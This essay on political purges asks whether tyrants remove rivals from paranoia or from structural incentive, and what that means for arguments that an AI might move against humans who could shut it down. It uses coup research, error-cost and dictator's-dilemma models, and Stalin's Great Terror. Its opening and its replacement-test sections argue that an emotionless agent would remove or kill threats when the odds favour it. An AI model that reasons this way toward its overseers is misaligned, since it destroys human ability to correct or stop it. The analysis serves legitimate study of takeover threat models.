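# Paranoia and Instrumental Logic in Tyrants' Purges, and What the Difference Means for Arguments About AI Takeover

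## Why purges appear in arguments about AI, and how to separate motive from incentive

A purge is a ruler's forcible removal of members of his own regime, by dismissal, exile, prison or death. Some writers who expect a very capable AI system to act against humans point to purges by rulers who took power and then removed the people who could take it back. They reason that rulers kill rivals because rivals can stop them, and that an AI system would have the same reason to move against humans, who could switch it off or retrain it.

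Critics reply that rulers kill because they are suspicious, vengeful, status-hungry primates, and a machine has no primate ancestors, so the history of purges is evidence about people and has no bearing on software. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have all defended versions of this view.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues for the analogy in some detail. The Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, Castro's revolutionaries, the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 and the Chinese Communists wanted very different things. According to the essay, they all ended up taking the same steps: secure the army and the police, "purge or neutralize rival centers of force", and take over the press, the schools and the courts. Each group needed power before it could carry out its program. The essay explicitly claims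 that competence is enough to explain this pattern, without spite or ambition. Five revolutions are limited evidence for that claim, especially since people with human tempers led all of them and the essay covers them in a few sentences.

The argument relies on a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. One person might be saving to open a bakery, another might want to sail round the world, and a third might want to put her children through university. This year they all need nearly the same things, such as money, good health and no trouble with the landlord, even if none of them values money for its own sake. The essay applies the same reasoning to machines. A system built to cure cancer and a system built to compute digits of pi both need computation, energy and physical security, and neither can finish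 its task if somebody shuts it down. Whether the thesis holds for real AI systems is a separate dispute. Purges matter to it because they look like a historical example, in which rulers with unrelated aims removed the people who could stop them.

### Purges, coups and coalitions

Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that most dictators do not control enough resources to govern alone, so they agree to share power with a set of notables, who may be generals, party secretaries or security chiefs. These notables form the ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps a ruler in power and who could together remove him. No court can enforce the agreement, because a court strong enough to do so would limit the power that the ruler and his allies want for themselves. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* presents a formal model in which the dictator can use his position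 to take more than his share, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup.

Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. This definition is broader than those of earlier scholars who limited coups to the armed forces, and narrower than those that included civilian groups and even mercenaries (Powell and Thyne 2011). Because the attempt must target the executive, they do not count the 1959 case in which military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi to resign but Frondizi stayed in office. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. When an attempt took place in Niger on 29 August 2026, they entered it provisionally and promised to code the outcome within a week.

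Coup-proofing is whatever a ruler does to keep a coup from starting or succeeding. Quinlivan named the practice in *Coup-proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose regimes exploited special loyalties, created parallel militaries and set up internal security agencies. Scholars still disagree about what counts. Jin (2024) reports in *Coup-proofing* that some include only measures that weaken the army's capacity to act, while others also include the money and political favours that make officers less inclined to attempt a coup. Purging officers is one of the weakening measures. It removes possible plotters and shows the remaining officers that the ruler can identify plotters.

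Scholars disagree about what counts as a purge. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, notes that some require prison or death while others include dismissals and even demotions. He proposes treating a purge as two decisions in sequence. The ruler first decides whether to demote the target or expel him from the regime. If he chooses expulsion, he then decides whether the target will live in obscurity at home or be exiled, imprisoned or executed. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe a different usage, in which a ruler who dismisses half his cabinet in a day has carried out a purge, but one who dismisses the same ministers one at a time has not, although the result may be the same. The broad definition, which includes the removal of a single person, is the useful one for a comparison with AI because exclusion matters there and pace hardly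 does.

A reshuffle moves officials between posts and keeps them in the coalition. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight chiefs of his security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Two became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two ran state companies, and only one retired. Baturo and Olar find that in the median year a dictator dismisses roughly one in seven of his top officials and reshuffles another one in seven. Matthews can count a demotion as a mild purge, while Baturo and Olar count it as a reshuffle.

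Mass repression differs from purging in its targets. Svolik distinguishes between the threats dictators face from the masses they rule and those they face from the elites they rule with. A ruler whose police fire on a crowd is dealing with the first kind of threat, and one who arrests his defence minister is dealing with the second. Some purges don't fit neatly into either category. Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass purges*, explain purges of ordinary party members and state bureaucrats as a way to motivate and screen large numbers of subordinates. These victims belonged to the regime, but few of them could have overthrown anybody. The argument about AI depends on the removal of rivals, which does not explain why a ruler would purge these people.

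### What the ruler felt, what the purge did, and who else would have ordered it

Arguments about purges tend to treat three questions as one, even though answering one may not answer the others. The questions are what the ruler felt when he gave the order, what the purge achieved for him, and whether another agent in his place would have given the same order.

On 24 July 2023 President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani. Two days later Tchiani launched a coup and ousted him. Bazoum lost the presidency because of his decision, but we can't infer from that whether he acted from fear, anger or a calm assessment of the reports he had. We also can't infer that the decision was foolish given what he knew, since a cautious agent with the same reports might have tried the same thing and been ousted too.

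Feelings are just as poor a guide to the other two answers. Baturo and Olar write that rulers remove people because of real or merely perceived threats, ideology, policy aims or whim. They also cite historians on dictators who purged simply to indulge themselves. But a ruler can enjoy a purge that also protects him, or dread one that he thinks is unavoidable. A ruler's diary full of rage at a murdered minister would show what he felt, but not whether a calmer man would have killed the minister anyway.

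The AI argument depends on the answer to that last question. A machine might face a dictator's situation without having any of his feelings, so we need to know how much of the purge the situation explains. Social scientists would call a reason to act that comes from an agent's goals, options, information and threats, and not from its temperament, a structural incentive.

### The replacement test

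One way to isolate the incentive is to imagine replacing the ruler with an agent that has the same goals, information and options but no emotions, so it feels no fear, bears no grudges and has no wish to rank above anyone. We can call this the replacement test. If the purge would still happen, the situation was enough to produce it, and if not, something in the ruler made the difference.

Political scientists have long used a closely related test. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, Greenstein (1967) recommended imagining how other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances, and judging from that how far the original actor's contribution was uniquely personal. He called this "substitutability". Greenstein's substitutes, however, are other politicians, who are also human. If every plausible successor to a dictator would have shot the same minister, Greenstein's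 exercise would rule out the dictator's personality as the explanation. Critics of the AI analogy could accept that result and still hold their position, because their claim concerns drives that all the candidates share. To test that claim, the replacement has to lack those drives.

The agent should receive the ruler's evidence but not his conclusions. If it starts out certain that the whole general staff is plotting, it will probably purge them, and we learn nothing about where that certainty came from. Its goal also shouldn't be the drive in dispute, because even a perfectly calm agent will humiliate its rivals if that is its goal. A fairer goal is to stay in office long enough to finish a land reform.

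Nobody can run this experiment on a real dictator, so the evidence has to be indirect. The most obvious check is whether purges track threat and opportunity. A calculating agent would purge when it had something to fear and could get away with it. These conditions can conflict, because a strong and restless army gives a ruler the most reason to purge but is also the most likely to strike back. That may be why, as Jin reports, some studies find that leaders turn to coup-proofing as the likelihood of a coup rises, while others find that they do so as it falls. Either pattern could come from calculation. Purges that tracked neither threat nor opportunity would count against it.

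The role of personality is harder to test. If rulers in similar positions behave differently, and the differences follow their temperaments, then position alone doesn't explain their behavior. Baturo and Olar think rulers have a good deal of choice, and observe that some dismiss people habitually while others reshuffle them even under serious threat. But they concede that no reliable psychological measurements of dictators exist, so researchers have to rely on biography and rough proxies. Even if differences in temperament turned out not to matter, a drive common to all rulers could still be at work.

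Another consideration is excess, or how far a purge went beyond what the danger required. Matthews separates the decision to expel a minister from the decision about what to do to him afterwards. Expulsion already takes away his post and his troops, so anything more needs a further reason. The ruler may fear that he will return with allies, as some exiles do, or may simply hate him. Excess is hard to judge because historians measure the danger with hindsight, while the ruler had to guess at it, so a purge that now looks wildly excessive may have seemed merely thorough at the time.

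An invented case shows how the test works. A president who came to power in a coup wants to stay long enough to complete a land reform. One of his generals, who commands the armoured division outside the capital, is ambitious and popular but has so far done nothing disloyal. Suppose that any coup attempt has a 50% chance of success, and that the president's four options carry the following risks over the next year.

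| What the president does | Chance of a coup attempt | Chance he loses office |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the general in command | 10% | 5% |
| Makes him an ambassador | 2% | 1% |
| Dismisses him, at home and resentful | 6% | 3% |
| Has him shot, which alarms the other officers | 8% | 4% |

An agent without emotions, in the president's place, would take the general away from his tanks by posting him to an embassy, and would not kill him. The incentive to remove him is therefore real. If the actual president shot the general and his brother, the situation explains why the general had to leave the division but not why the two men were killed, so the test works better on each part of a purge than on the whole.

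If the other officers despised the general and would barely react to his death, the chance of an attempt after an execution would fall to 1%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of losing office would fall to 0.5%, and the agent would have him shot. It would feel no anger towards him, but it would also have no pity or old friendship to restrain it. Critics who stress the drives that a machine would lack do not always count such restraints among them.

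One limit of the test is that it can make "psychological" and "instrumental" explanations look like rivals when often they are not. People eat because they are hungry and also because their bodies need fuel, and hunger is how that need gets them to eat. Fear may work the same way in a ruler. If he has a general arrested because the man frightens him, and the man really was dangerous, both the fear and the danger help explain the arrest. So evidence that a dictator was terrified doesn't show that his situation played no part.

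The same point is also a problem for the opposing argument. An incentive affects behavior only if the agent responds to it. A frightened ruler reacts to a dangerous general even if he hasn't reasoned it through. An agent without fear would have to work out that the general was dangerous, and if it never planned that far ahead, it would leave him in place, however good the reason to remove him.

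## Paranoia as an illness and suspicion as a policy

People often call a ruler who purges his allies paranoid, but the word has two meanings, and the replacement test gives different results for each. Clinical paranoia is a fixed belief in persecution that does not respond to evidence. Strategic suspicion is the practice of treating people as likely enemies because missing a real plot would hurt the ruler far more than punishing an innocent person. An agent without emotions would have no particular reason to be clinically paranoid, but it might well adopt strategic suspicion.

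*Paranoia and the social representation of others* identifies two components of paranoia. A person has unfounded ideas that harm will come to him, and he thinks that other people intend it. Anxiety helps the belief persist, because someone who avoids the people he fears never finds out that they meant no harm. Tucker (1965), in *The Dictator and Totalitarianism*, cites the American Psychiatric Association's 1952 handbook, which describes a system of beliefs that grows slowly, often by logical steps from a misreading of a real event, and leaves the rest of the personality fairly intact. A ruler with this illness could still read budgets, chair meetings and organise a purge efficiently, so an orderly purge is not evidence that he was well.

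What changes a ruler's mind is better evidence of whether his suspicion is strategic or deluded. Suppose he suspects that the head of his air force has taken money from a neighbouring state, and his investigators spend six months on the case and find nothing. If his suspicion is strategic, it should fall, and fall further the better he thinks the investigators are. If he is deluded, he may decide that the investigators are in on it. Now suppose the neighbouring government collapses and can't pay anybody. The strategic ruler worries less, while the deluded one decides that someone else is paying the air force chief.

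Milder paranoia is harder to tell apart from strategy, and it is common. *Paranoia and conspiracy* cites estimates that a third of the general population often has paranoid thoughts, with more severe thoughts progressively rarer. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes an experiment in which people judged the motives of another player who decided how to divide some money. People with higher paranoia scores more often suspected the player of wanting to harm or outdo them, even when doing so would have cost him money. But the gap between high and low scorers stayed the same however much it would have cost him. The researchers concluded that paranoid people have a lower threshold for detecting threats and do not simply ignore circumstances. A mildly paranoid ruler might therefore behave much like a calm one who had more to lose.

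### The error-cost rule

Strategic suspicion can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a particular man is plotting, *C* the cost to the ruler of removing a loyal man, and *L* the cost of leaving a plotter in place. If the ruler removes him, he wastes a loyal man with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If he leaves him alone, his expected cost is *pL*. Removal is cheaper when

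*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose that leaving a plotter in place harms the ruler 99 times as much as losing a loyal officer. The threshold is then 1%, and the ruler should remove anyone more likely than that to be plotting.

Suppose the ruler has 1,000 officers, of whom 20 are plotting, and he can't tell which. Each officer has a 2% chance of being a plotter, which is above the threshold, so the rule has him purge all 1,000, including 980 innocent men. By his own accounting he comes out ahead, since he loses 980 units by purging them and would lose 1,980 by leaving everyone in place. He doesn't need to hate any of them or believe that any particular officer is guilty, and he removes each man while thinking him 98% likely to be innocent.

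Better information makes the purge much smaller. Suppose a competent investigation picks out 100 officers, 18 of whom are plotters, and leaves 2 plotters among the other 900. A man in the suspect group has an 18% chance of being guilty, while a man outside it has a chance of about 0.2%. Under the rule, the ruler removes the 100 and spares the 900. He still punishes 82 innocent men, but the total loss falls from 980 to 280. Reducing the danger from plotters can also shrink the purge. If the ruler acquires a reliable bodyguard and the loss from leaving a plotter in place drops from 99 to 40, the threshold rises to about 2.4% and he should leave all 1,000 officers alone, even without an investigation.

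The rule treats each removal as a separate decision, which is reasonable for one man but much less so for an army. The first colonel removed has a deputy who can do his job. By the five-hundredth, lieutenants are commanding regiments, and the ruler may lose his country to a foreign army. We can represent this loss by the square of the number removed, divided by 1,000. The ruler still can't tell plotters from loyal men, so he removes officers at random, and the figures below are averages.

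| Officers removed | Cost of loyal men removed | Cost of plotters left | Shortage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |
| 200 | 196 | 1,584 | 40 | 1,820 |
| 500 | 490 | 990 | 250 | 1,730 |
| 800 | 784 | 396 | 640 | 1,820 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,980 |

The ruler now does best by removing half the officers, and removing all of them is no better than removing none. If the harm from a shortage of officers rose more steeply, the best number would be lower still. So a ruler who applies the rule to one officer after another, without noticing the effect on the army, will purge too much by his own standards. A calculating agent could make this mistake, but it wouldn't need to be clever to avoid it.

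The rule makes two other important simplifications. It multiplies the danger by the number of plotters, but a ruler can lose office only once, and arresting three of twenty plotters may ruin the plans of the other seventeen. It also treats the number of plotters as fixed, but a large purge may frighten loyal officers into joining them.

The cost *C* is what the ruler loses by removing an innocent man, not what the man loses. A ruler who cared enough about his officers to value each loyal one at 10 units would have a threshold of about 9% and would not purge this army. The ruler's goals therefore determine *C*, while the danger and his ignorance come from his situation.

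### The dictator's dilemma

The ruler in the example starts out unable to tell his officers apart, and real rulers often can't either. One reason, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) gives in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, is that a dictator can't use force or money to find out whether his people really admire him or are only obeying an order to admire him. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

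Fear makes people conceal their discontent, so the more a ruler frightens them, the less he can learn from what they say. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, adds that repression alone therefore can't keep a dictator in power, and that successful dictators repress some groups and secure the loyalty of others.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a formal model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. If he is popular the crowd always cheers. If he is unpopular it cheers anyway with probability *q*, which rises with the repressiveness of the regime. When the prior chance that he is popular is *p*, the chance after a cheer is

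*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose a ruler initially puts the chance that he is popular at 40%. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets a fake cheer only 10% of the time, hearing a cheer raises that chance to about 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets a fake cheer 90% of the time, it raises the chance only to about 43%, so he learns almost nothing.

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always saves him in the model, but it costs him something, though less in more repressive regimes because the police are already on the payroll. If he stays passive and the opposition challenges him, he survives only if he really is popular. In the mild regime the opposition believes the cheers and doesn't challenge him, so he faces no dilemma. In a very repressive regime nobody believes them, and the ruler mobilises against a threat that may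 not exist. In regimes between the two, the ruler gambles that the cheers are real and the opposition gambles that they aren't, if he was unlikely to be popular in the first place. Gehlbach and his co-authors compare this to the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who expected support from a Bucharest crowd in 1989, was jeered, and was dead within four days.

The model qualifies Wintrobe's claim that a more feared dictator has more to fear. Repression deprives the ruler of information but also makes it easier for him to defend himself without it, so it can make him more or less safe overall. The ruler in the model has no feelings and decides by weighing the value of office against the burden of mobilising, yet he still sends out the police when there may be nothing to suppress. That supports the structural explanation, though only by analogy, because Gehlbach and colleagues model a challenge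 by an opposition with public support, not a purge of generals. Applying the result to purges requires assuming that a general's oath of loyalty is about as informative as a frightened crowd's applause, which seems plausible.

The dilemma also makes the two kinds of paranoia harder to distinguish. In the *Hiero*, a dialogue by the ancient Greek writer Xenophon, a despot explains that killing the men he feared leaves him more on his guard than before. He could be a sick man whom no amount of safety would reassure, or a sane one who realises that each execution has taught the survivors to hide their opinions better. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper by Egorov and Sonin, describes a related spiral in which repression raises the future stakes for a dictator, who then chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence. He then makes bad decisions that better-informed subordinates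 have no chance to stop.

### Barnett and Harrison on Stalin

Economic historians disagreed about whether this kind of reasoning fits Joseph Stalin. Harrison (2005), in *Stalin and Our Times*, argued that Stalin was not mad and stayed competent until his last years. Citing Wintrobe, he wrote that a dictator risks either seeing conspiracies that don't exist or missing ones that do, and that a risk-averse dictator will prefer the first error.

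Vincent Barnett attacked this essay the following year in *Europe-Asia Studies*. He argued that Stalin's actions appear rational only from the point of view of a dictator who was paranoid about his own position and his country's, and who had a poor grasp of economics. He called this "pseudo-rational choice irrationality". He thought that saying Stalin calculated the minimum of murderous terror he needed would stretch the word "rational" into its opposite, and he asked whether Harrison would say the same of Hitler's murder of the Jews.

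Barnett's objection is serious because the error-cost rule takes the probability of guilt as an input, however the ruler arrived at it. A ruler who believes, on no evidence, that each of his officers has a 50% chance of being a traitor can apply the rule correctly and shoot them all. A calm agent with the same evidence would never have arrived at 50%.

Harrison (2006), in *The Rational-Choice Dictator*, replied that he had no objection to "paranoia" as a metaphor, as long as nobody took it for a clinical diagnosis. He treated "Stalin was a rational dictator" as a hypothesis that can start an inquiry, and argued that "Stalin was paranoid" ends the inquiry because it attributes Stalin's actions to a state of mind that social science can't explain. He also distinguished private rationality (whether a decision served Stalin) from social rationality (whether it served the country). He declined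 to give a view on Hitler.

In both pieces, Harrison suggests that instinct leads many people who want to dominate others to the same choices as calculation would, and that competition for power weeds out those with the wrong instincts. He didn't claim that Stalin made formal calculations. If Harrison is right, Stalin could have been frightened and vindictive and still have done roughly what a calculating man would have done.

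I think Harrison is right that extreme suspicion doesn't require an illness, because the dictator's dilemma can produce it in a healthy person. But that only shows how a sane ruler could become so suspicious, not that this is how Stalin did. A diagnosis also doesn't have to end the inquiry, since historians can use it to predict how a ruler will treat new evidence. The complaint that it ends the inquiry is fairer when a historian infers the illness from the purge and then explains the purge by the illness. Tucker reports that Alex Inkeles, a scholar of totalitarianism, objected in the 1950s that paranoia served as a "residual category", a label for whatever other explanations couldn't account for.

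Rational choice can become a residual category too. In his 2005 essay, Harrison argues that a reputation for cruelty, caprice and resistance to facts can help a ruler, because subordinates who can predict him will give him whatever information gets them the decision they want. He admits that Stalin often kept up repression that was plainly failing, for instance against the grain trade in the early 1930s and against workers after the war, and suggests that Stalin may have been protecting a reputation for intransigence. On this account, a ruler is rational whether he responds to evidence or ignores it to guard his reputation, so it is hard to think of any behavior that would count against the theory. Harrison's working rule is that if we don't understand what people do, we must be missing something. That is good advice for a researcher, but it gives us no reason to believe that an unemotional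 agent would have ordered the same purge.

Specific rational-choice models are easier to refute. Lskavyan (2007), in *A Rational Choice Explanation for Stalin's “Great Terror”*, treats the Soviet Union as a single firm in which Stalin alone kept the profits, pay was too weak an incentive and mass shirking was a real threat. Harrison, in reply, instead suggests, as an example of a general motive, that Stalin killed people because he believed it would insure his regime. Both explanations are rational, but the victims should differ. Terror against shirking should fall on people who work badly, and terror as insurance should fall on people who could help overthrow the ruler or might side with an invader, so arrest records could count against either explanation.

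We can also test the appeal to reputation. A ruler who only pretends to ignore facts should ignore them in front of his subordinates but use them in private. Secret intelligence is a good test because few people know what it contains. Before the German invasion of 1941, Stalin received warnings from his spies and dismissed them as British deception. In a scholarly exchange published by ISSF, critics of the contributor Roberts ask what sort of person would believe that hundreds of previously reliable spies, from Berlin to Tokyo, had suddenly become tools of British intelligence. They attribute Stalin's denial more to paranoia than to the quality of the information.

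The case doesn't fit strategic suspicion well either. Missing a German attack was about the worst error Stalin could make, so under the error-cost rule he should have prepared even if he thought an attack unlikely, unless he expected the preparations to provoke one. In *Just like that*, a review of Stephen Kotkin's biography, Fitzpatrick (2018) describes him as intensely suspicious of almost everyone but not suspicious enough of Hitler, and as inclined to paranoia but able to control it. Harrison himself lists 1941 among Stalin's worst mistakes and infers that dictators are more prone to some errors than to others, and may even be "driven" to them. That is in tension with his reply to Barnett, in which the first principle of rational choice is that people choose and are not driven.

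### Psychological explanations

Political scientists had written a great deal about totalitarian systems, but Tucker thought they had hardly got further than Plato's sketch of the tyrant in *The Republic* in understanding the dictator as a personality type. According to Allen's student guide to writings on Stalin's mental health, Tucker held that Hitler and Stalin both showed paranoid conditions, and that their needs as paranoid people shaped what their states did as well as how they behaved in private.

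Tucker notes that the conspiracy themes Stalin had added to official ideology largely subsided after his death, which provides a rough replacement test. The same party governed through much the same institutions, so holding Stalin's office didn't by itself seem to require those themes. But many of the suspects were already dead by then, so Stalin's successors may have had less to fear.

It is unclear whether a mentally ill person could win power. Tucker cites the sociologist Edward Shils, who argued that American nativist leaders with strong paranoid tendencies lacked the flexible self-control needed to build an organisation. He also cites Arnold Rogow's study of James Forrestal, an American defence secretary whose colleagues consulted him less and less as he grew more tense. A dictator's colleagues can't so easily stop consulting him, so an illness that developed after he took power might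 not meet this resistance. Many people have persecutory thoughts, but very few of them command a secret police. Wheatcroft (2006), who also replied to Barnett, separates what contributed to Stalin's paranoia from what enabled it to cause mass killing.

Raymond Birt looked to Stalin's childhood for the source of his suspicion. In Allen's summary of Birt's 1993 article, paranoia often begins when a child both depends on his father and feels threatened by him, and Stalin's father was a violent drunk. Birt thought that Stalin in power was protecting a narcissistic ego against outside threats. This may explain why Stalin was more suspicious than his colleagues, but his childhood ended before 1900, so it doesn't explain why he killed so many of them in the late 1930s and not ten years earlier.

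A physical illness would be stronger evidence, and there are signs that Stalin had one, but it came too late to explain a terror that peaked some fifteen years before he died. Alexander Myasnikov, one of his doctors, wrote in his diary that hardened arteries could have affected Stalin's decisions. Harrison accepts that Stalin seems to have been developing dementia by the end of his life, and adds that it did little harm to his authority.

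A newer theory connects paranoia with strategy more directly. The psychologists Nichola Raihani and Vaughan Bell argued in 2019 that paranoia comes from mental mechanisms that evolved to manage conflict between groups. *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism are associated with perceived status* calls this the "coalitional" account, which holds that paranoia is most likely when a hostile group threatens a person. It also cites a study in which people who placed themselves at the very top or the very bottom of the social ladder reported more paranoia than those in the middle. That fits a ruler surrounded by ambitious subordinates, although the study did not include any dictators.

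Natural selection could have favoured such a bias for the same reason that a ruler following the error-cost rule condemns innocent officers. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* sets out the argument that missing a real conspiracy could be fatal, while imagining one usually did less harm, so humans may have evolved to see too many. Psychologists call this error management theory. If it is right, a ruler's paranoia and his strategic suspicion are not really competing explanations, because his paranoia is an inherited approximation to the rule. But evolution would have set the threshold for suspicion according to how much each error harmed our ancestors. A modern ruler with a large army to run and competent investigators to consult might do better with a different threshold.

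*Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia* reports an experiment in which participants played a game where either player could strike first, and attacking was costly to the attacker. Participants who thought their opponent wanted to come out ahead of them were more likely to strike. People with higher paranoia scores were more likely to suspect this, although the costs gave the opponent no good reason to attack. A calm player who considered only those costs would have left the opponent alone. But even a calm player would have had a reason to attack if they knew that the opponent might be paranoid and so might strike first.

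## Stalin's Great Terror as a test case

Joseph Stalin's Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 is hard to reconcile with the view that rulers purge by calculation, because most of the people he killed could not have overthrown him. It is also unusually well documented, although many secret police files remain closed. Since the Soviet archives began to open in the 1990s, researchers have recovered orders, arrest dates and victims' service records, so they can now debate Stalin's motives without relying on guesses about his mind.

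According to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's biography *Stalin*, repression of party officials and former oppositionists grew through the first half of 1937, and in August it spread to ordinary citizens. By November 1938 the secret police, the NKVD, had arrested about 1.6 million people and shot some 700,000 of them, or roughly 1,500 a day.

Only part of the Great Terror was a purge of the regime's own members. Among the party elite, the police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the Seventeenth Party Congress and executed 848, according to later figures from Nikita Khrushchev cited in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006). In June 1937 a closed court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence commissar, and seven other commanders of leading a "military-fascist plot", and all eight had been executed by the next day.

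Most victims, however, held no power. The Politburo approved NKVD Order No. 00447 of 30 July 1937, which set quotas for how many people each region should shoot and how many it should send to the camps. Separate "national operations" targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities with ties to foreign countries. In November 1938 Stalin ended the campaign with a single decree. He blamed its excesses on Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, and later had him shot.

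### Illness, bad intelligence or preparation for war

One explanation for the Terror is Stalin's own temperament. Khlevniuk thinks it is impossible to prove clinically that Stalin was insane, but he quotes Arkady Rozengolts, the commissar for foreign trade, who knew Stalin well and called him "suspicious to the point of insanity". Rozengolts recalled that Stalin used to sign papers calmly but by 1937 was falling into fits of rage. This statement comes from Rozengolts's NKVD case file, so it may not be candid. If temperament drove the killing, the killing should have followed Stalin's moods and grudges, depended little on whether the victims could threaten him, and continued when the evidence against them collapsed.

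James Harris puts more weight on the reports that Stalin read. Summarising his book *The Great Fear* for The Conversation, he argues that the Bolsheviks blamed the failure of earlier revolutions on leaders who had underestimated the counter-revolution, and so built elaborate systems for collecting information about threats. The resulting reports were badly exaggerated, and the leadership spent much of the 1920s and 1930s expecting an invasion by nonexistent coalitions of capitalist states. Stalin also set production targets that nobody could meet, then mistook the resulting breakdowns and complaints for sabotage.

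According to *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025), another historian, Peter Whitewood, believes that Stalin sanctioned the wider Terror only after becoming convinced of a large conspiracy among army officers. If Harris and Whitewood are right, Stalin's fear was sincere and his information was bad. We would then expect arrests to follow the reports, with the police moving from a supposed plotter to the people around him.

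Khlevniuk explains the Terror mainly as preparation for war. The Bolsheviks had come to power through one war and believed another could remove them. In October 1936 a Nationalist general in the Spanish Civil War claimed to have a "fifth column" inside Madrid that would rise to help his troops, and Soviet leaders soon adopted the phrase. Stalin blamed the Spanish Republic's defeats on traitors at its headquarters. In June 1937 he told a military council that the army plotters had wanted to turn the USSR into another Spain.

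Harrison, in *The Dictator and Defense*, accepts that Stalin was personally secure in 1937 but considers this irrelevant, because Stalin was acting against people who would turn on him only after an invasion and might sincerely believe themselves loyal in peacetime. Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov defended the policy in old age by asking "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off". If Harrison is right, the timing of the purges should follow the danger of war, and the victims should be people with the means or a motive to help an invader, whatever they had done so far.

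Harrison also offers a reason why a growing foreign threat would lead to killings at home. An army takes years to build, while Stalin could increase repression within weeks. A ruler who suddenly thinks war is closer will use whatever he can change quickly, even if tanks would be more useful against the enemy.

The timing fits this account fairly well. The Terror grew alongside the war in Spain, the pact between Germany and Japan in November 1936, and Japan's invasion of China in July 1937. The secrecy of the shootings fits too. Harrison points out that a ruler who only wanted to frighten people could have put a few of them through well-publicised trials. Stalin did hold such trials, but he also had hundreds of thousands of people shot in secret, which makes more sense if he wanted them gone. An illness alone would not explain the timing or the secrecy.

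Bad intelligence and prevention are harder to separate. Harris too describes the Terror as pre-emptive action against a supposed fifth column, and Khlevniuk thinks the leaders imagined one many times larger than any that could have existed. He adds that Stalin's rage contributed to the scale and brutality of the killing. So Stalin may have acted preventively on a greatly inflated estimate of the danger. If so, the result of the replacement test depends on where that estimate came from.

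If the police misled Stalin, they would have misled a calm reader too. But Stalin influenced what the police told him. He ordered Yezhov to have particular prisoners beaten, and in one note he wrote, "You don't need to 'check,' you need to arrest." Harrison thinks Stalin was teaching his subordinates to construct evidence for a hidden truth he believed he had already seen, rather than asking them for lies. An unemotional agent trying to count its enemies would not corrupt its own source of information like this. It might do so if it had already decided whom to kill and needed confessions only as a pretext.

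### Knowingly killing people who are not enemies

Gregory and colleagues try to explain the campaigns against ordinary citizens and explicitly exclude the purge of the elite. Their model divides the population into enemies, who want to overthrow the dictator, and "passives", who don't. The dictator falls if the enemies' share of the population exceeds a limit, which rises with his control over the army and police. His police label every citizen as an enemy or a passive, and each label has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The dictator knows how many enemies there are and how reliable the labels are, but not which labels are wrong.

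Let *α* be the share of enemies, *θ* the share he can tolerate and *ρ* the chance that a label is right. Among the people whom the police label as enemies, the share who really are enemies is

*s* = *ρα* / (*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)).

If he removes a fraction *m* of the population, all of them from the labelled group, then *α* − *sm* enemies remain among 1 − *m* people. He needs that ratio to fall to *θ*, so he has to remove

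*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*s* − *θ*).

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 100 enemies, and its dictator can tolerate enemies making up 5% of the people who remain after a purge. If his labels of who is an enemy are always right, he removes 53 people, all of them enemies. If the labels are right 80% of the time, he has to remove 194 people, 134 of them harmless. At 70%, he removes 321, of whom 255 are harmless, and he knows he is killing more than three times as many people as there are enemies in the town. A more secure dictator would remove far fewer people. If he could tolerate 8%, he would remove only 88 with labels that are right 80% of the time.

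As with the error-cost rule, poor information leads a calm ruler to condemn people he thinks are probably innocent. Gregory and his co-authors compare the model with the archival record of three campaigns: the 1930 campaign against the kulaks (peasants the regime classed as rich), the mass operations under Order No. 00447, and the national operations. The quotas appear in the documents as "limits".

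| Campaign | Initial limit | Shot | Imprisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulaks, January to May 1930 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 47,000 | 65,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | 269,000 | 352,520 | 319,811 | 672,331 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | none | 247,175 | 96,556 | 343,731 |

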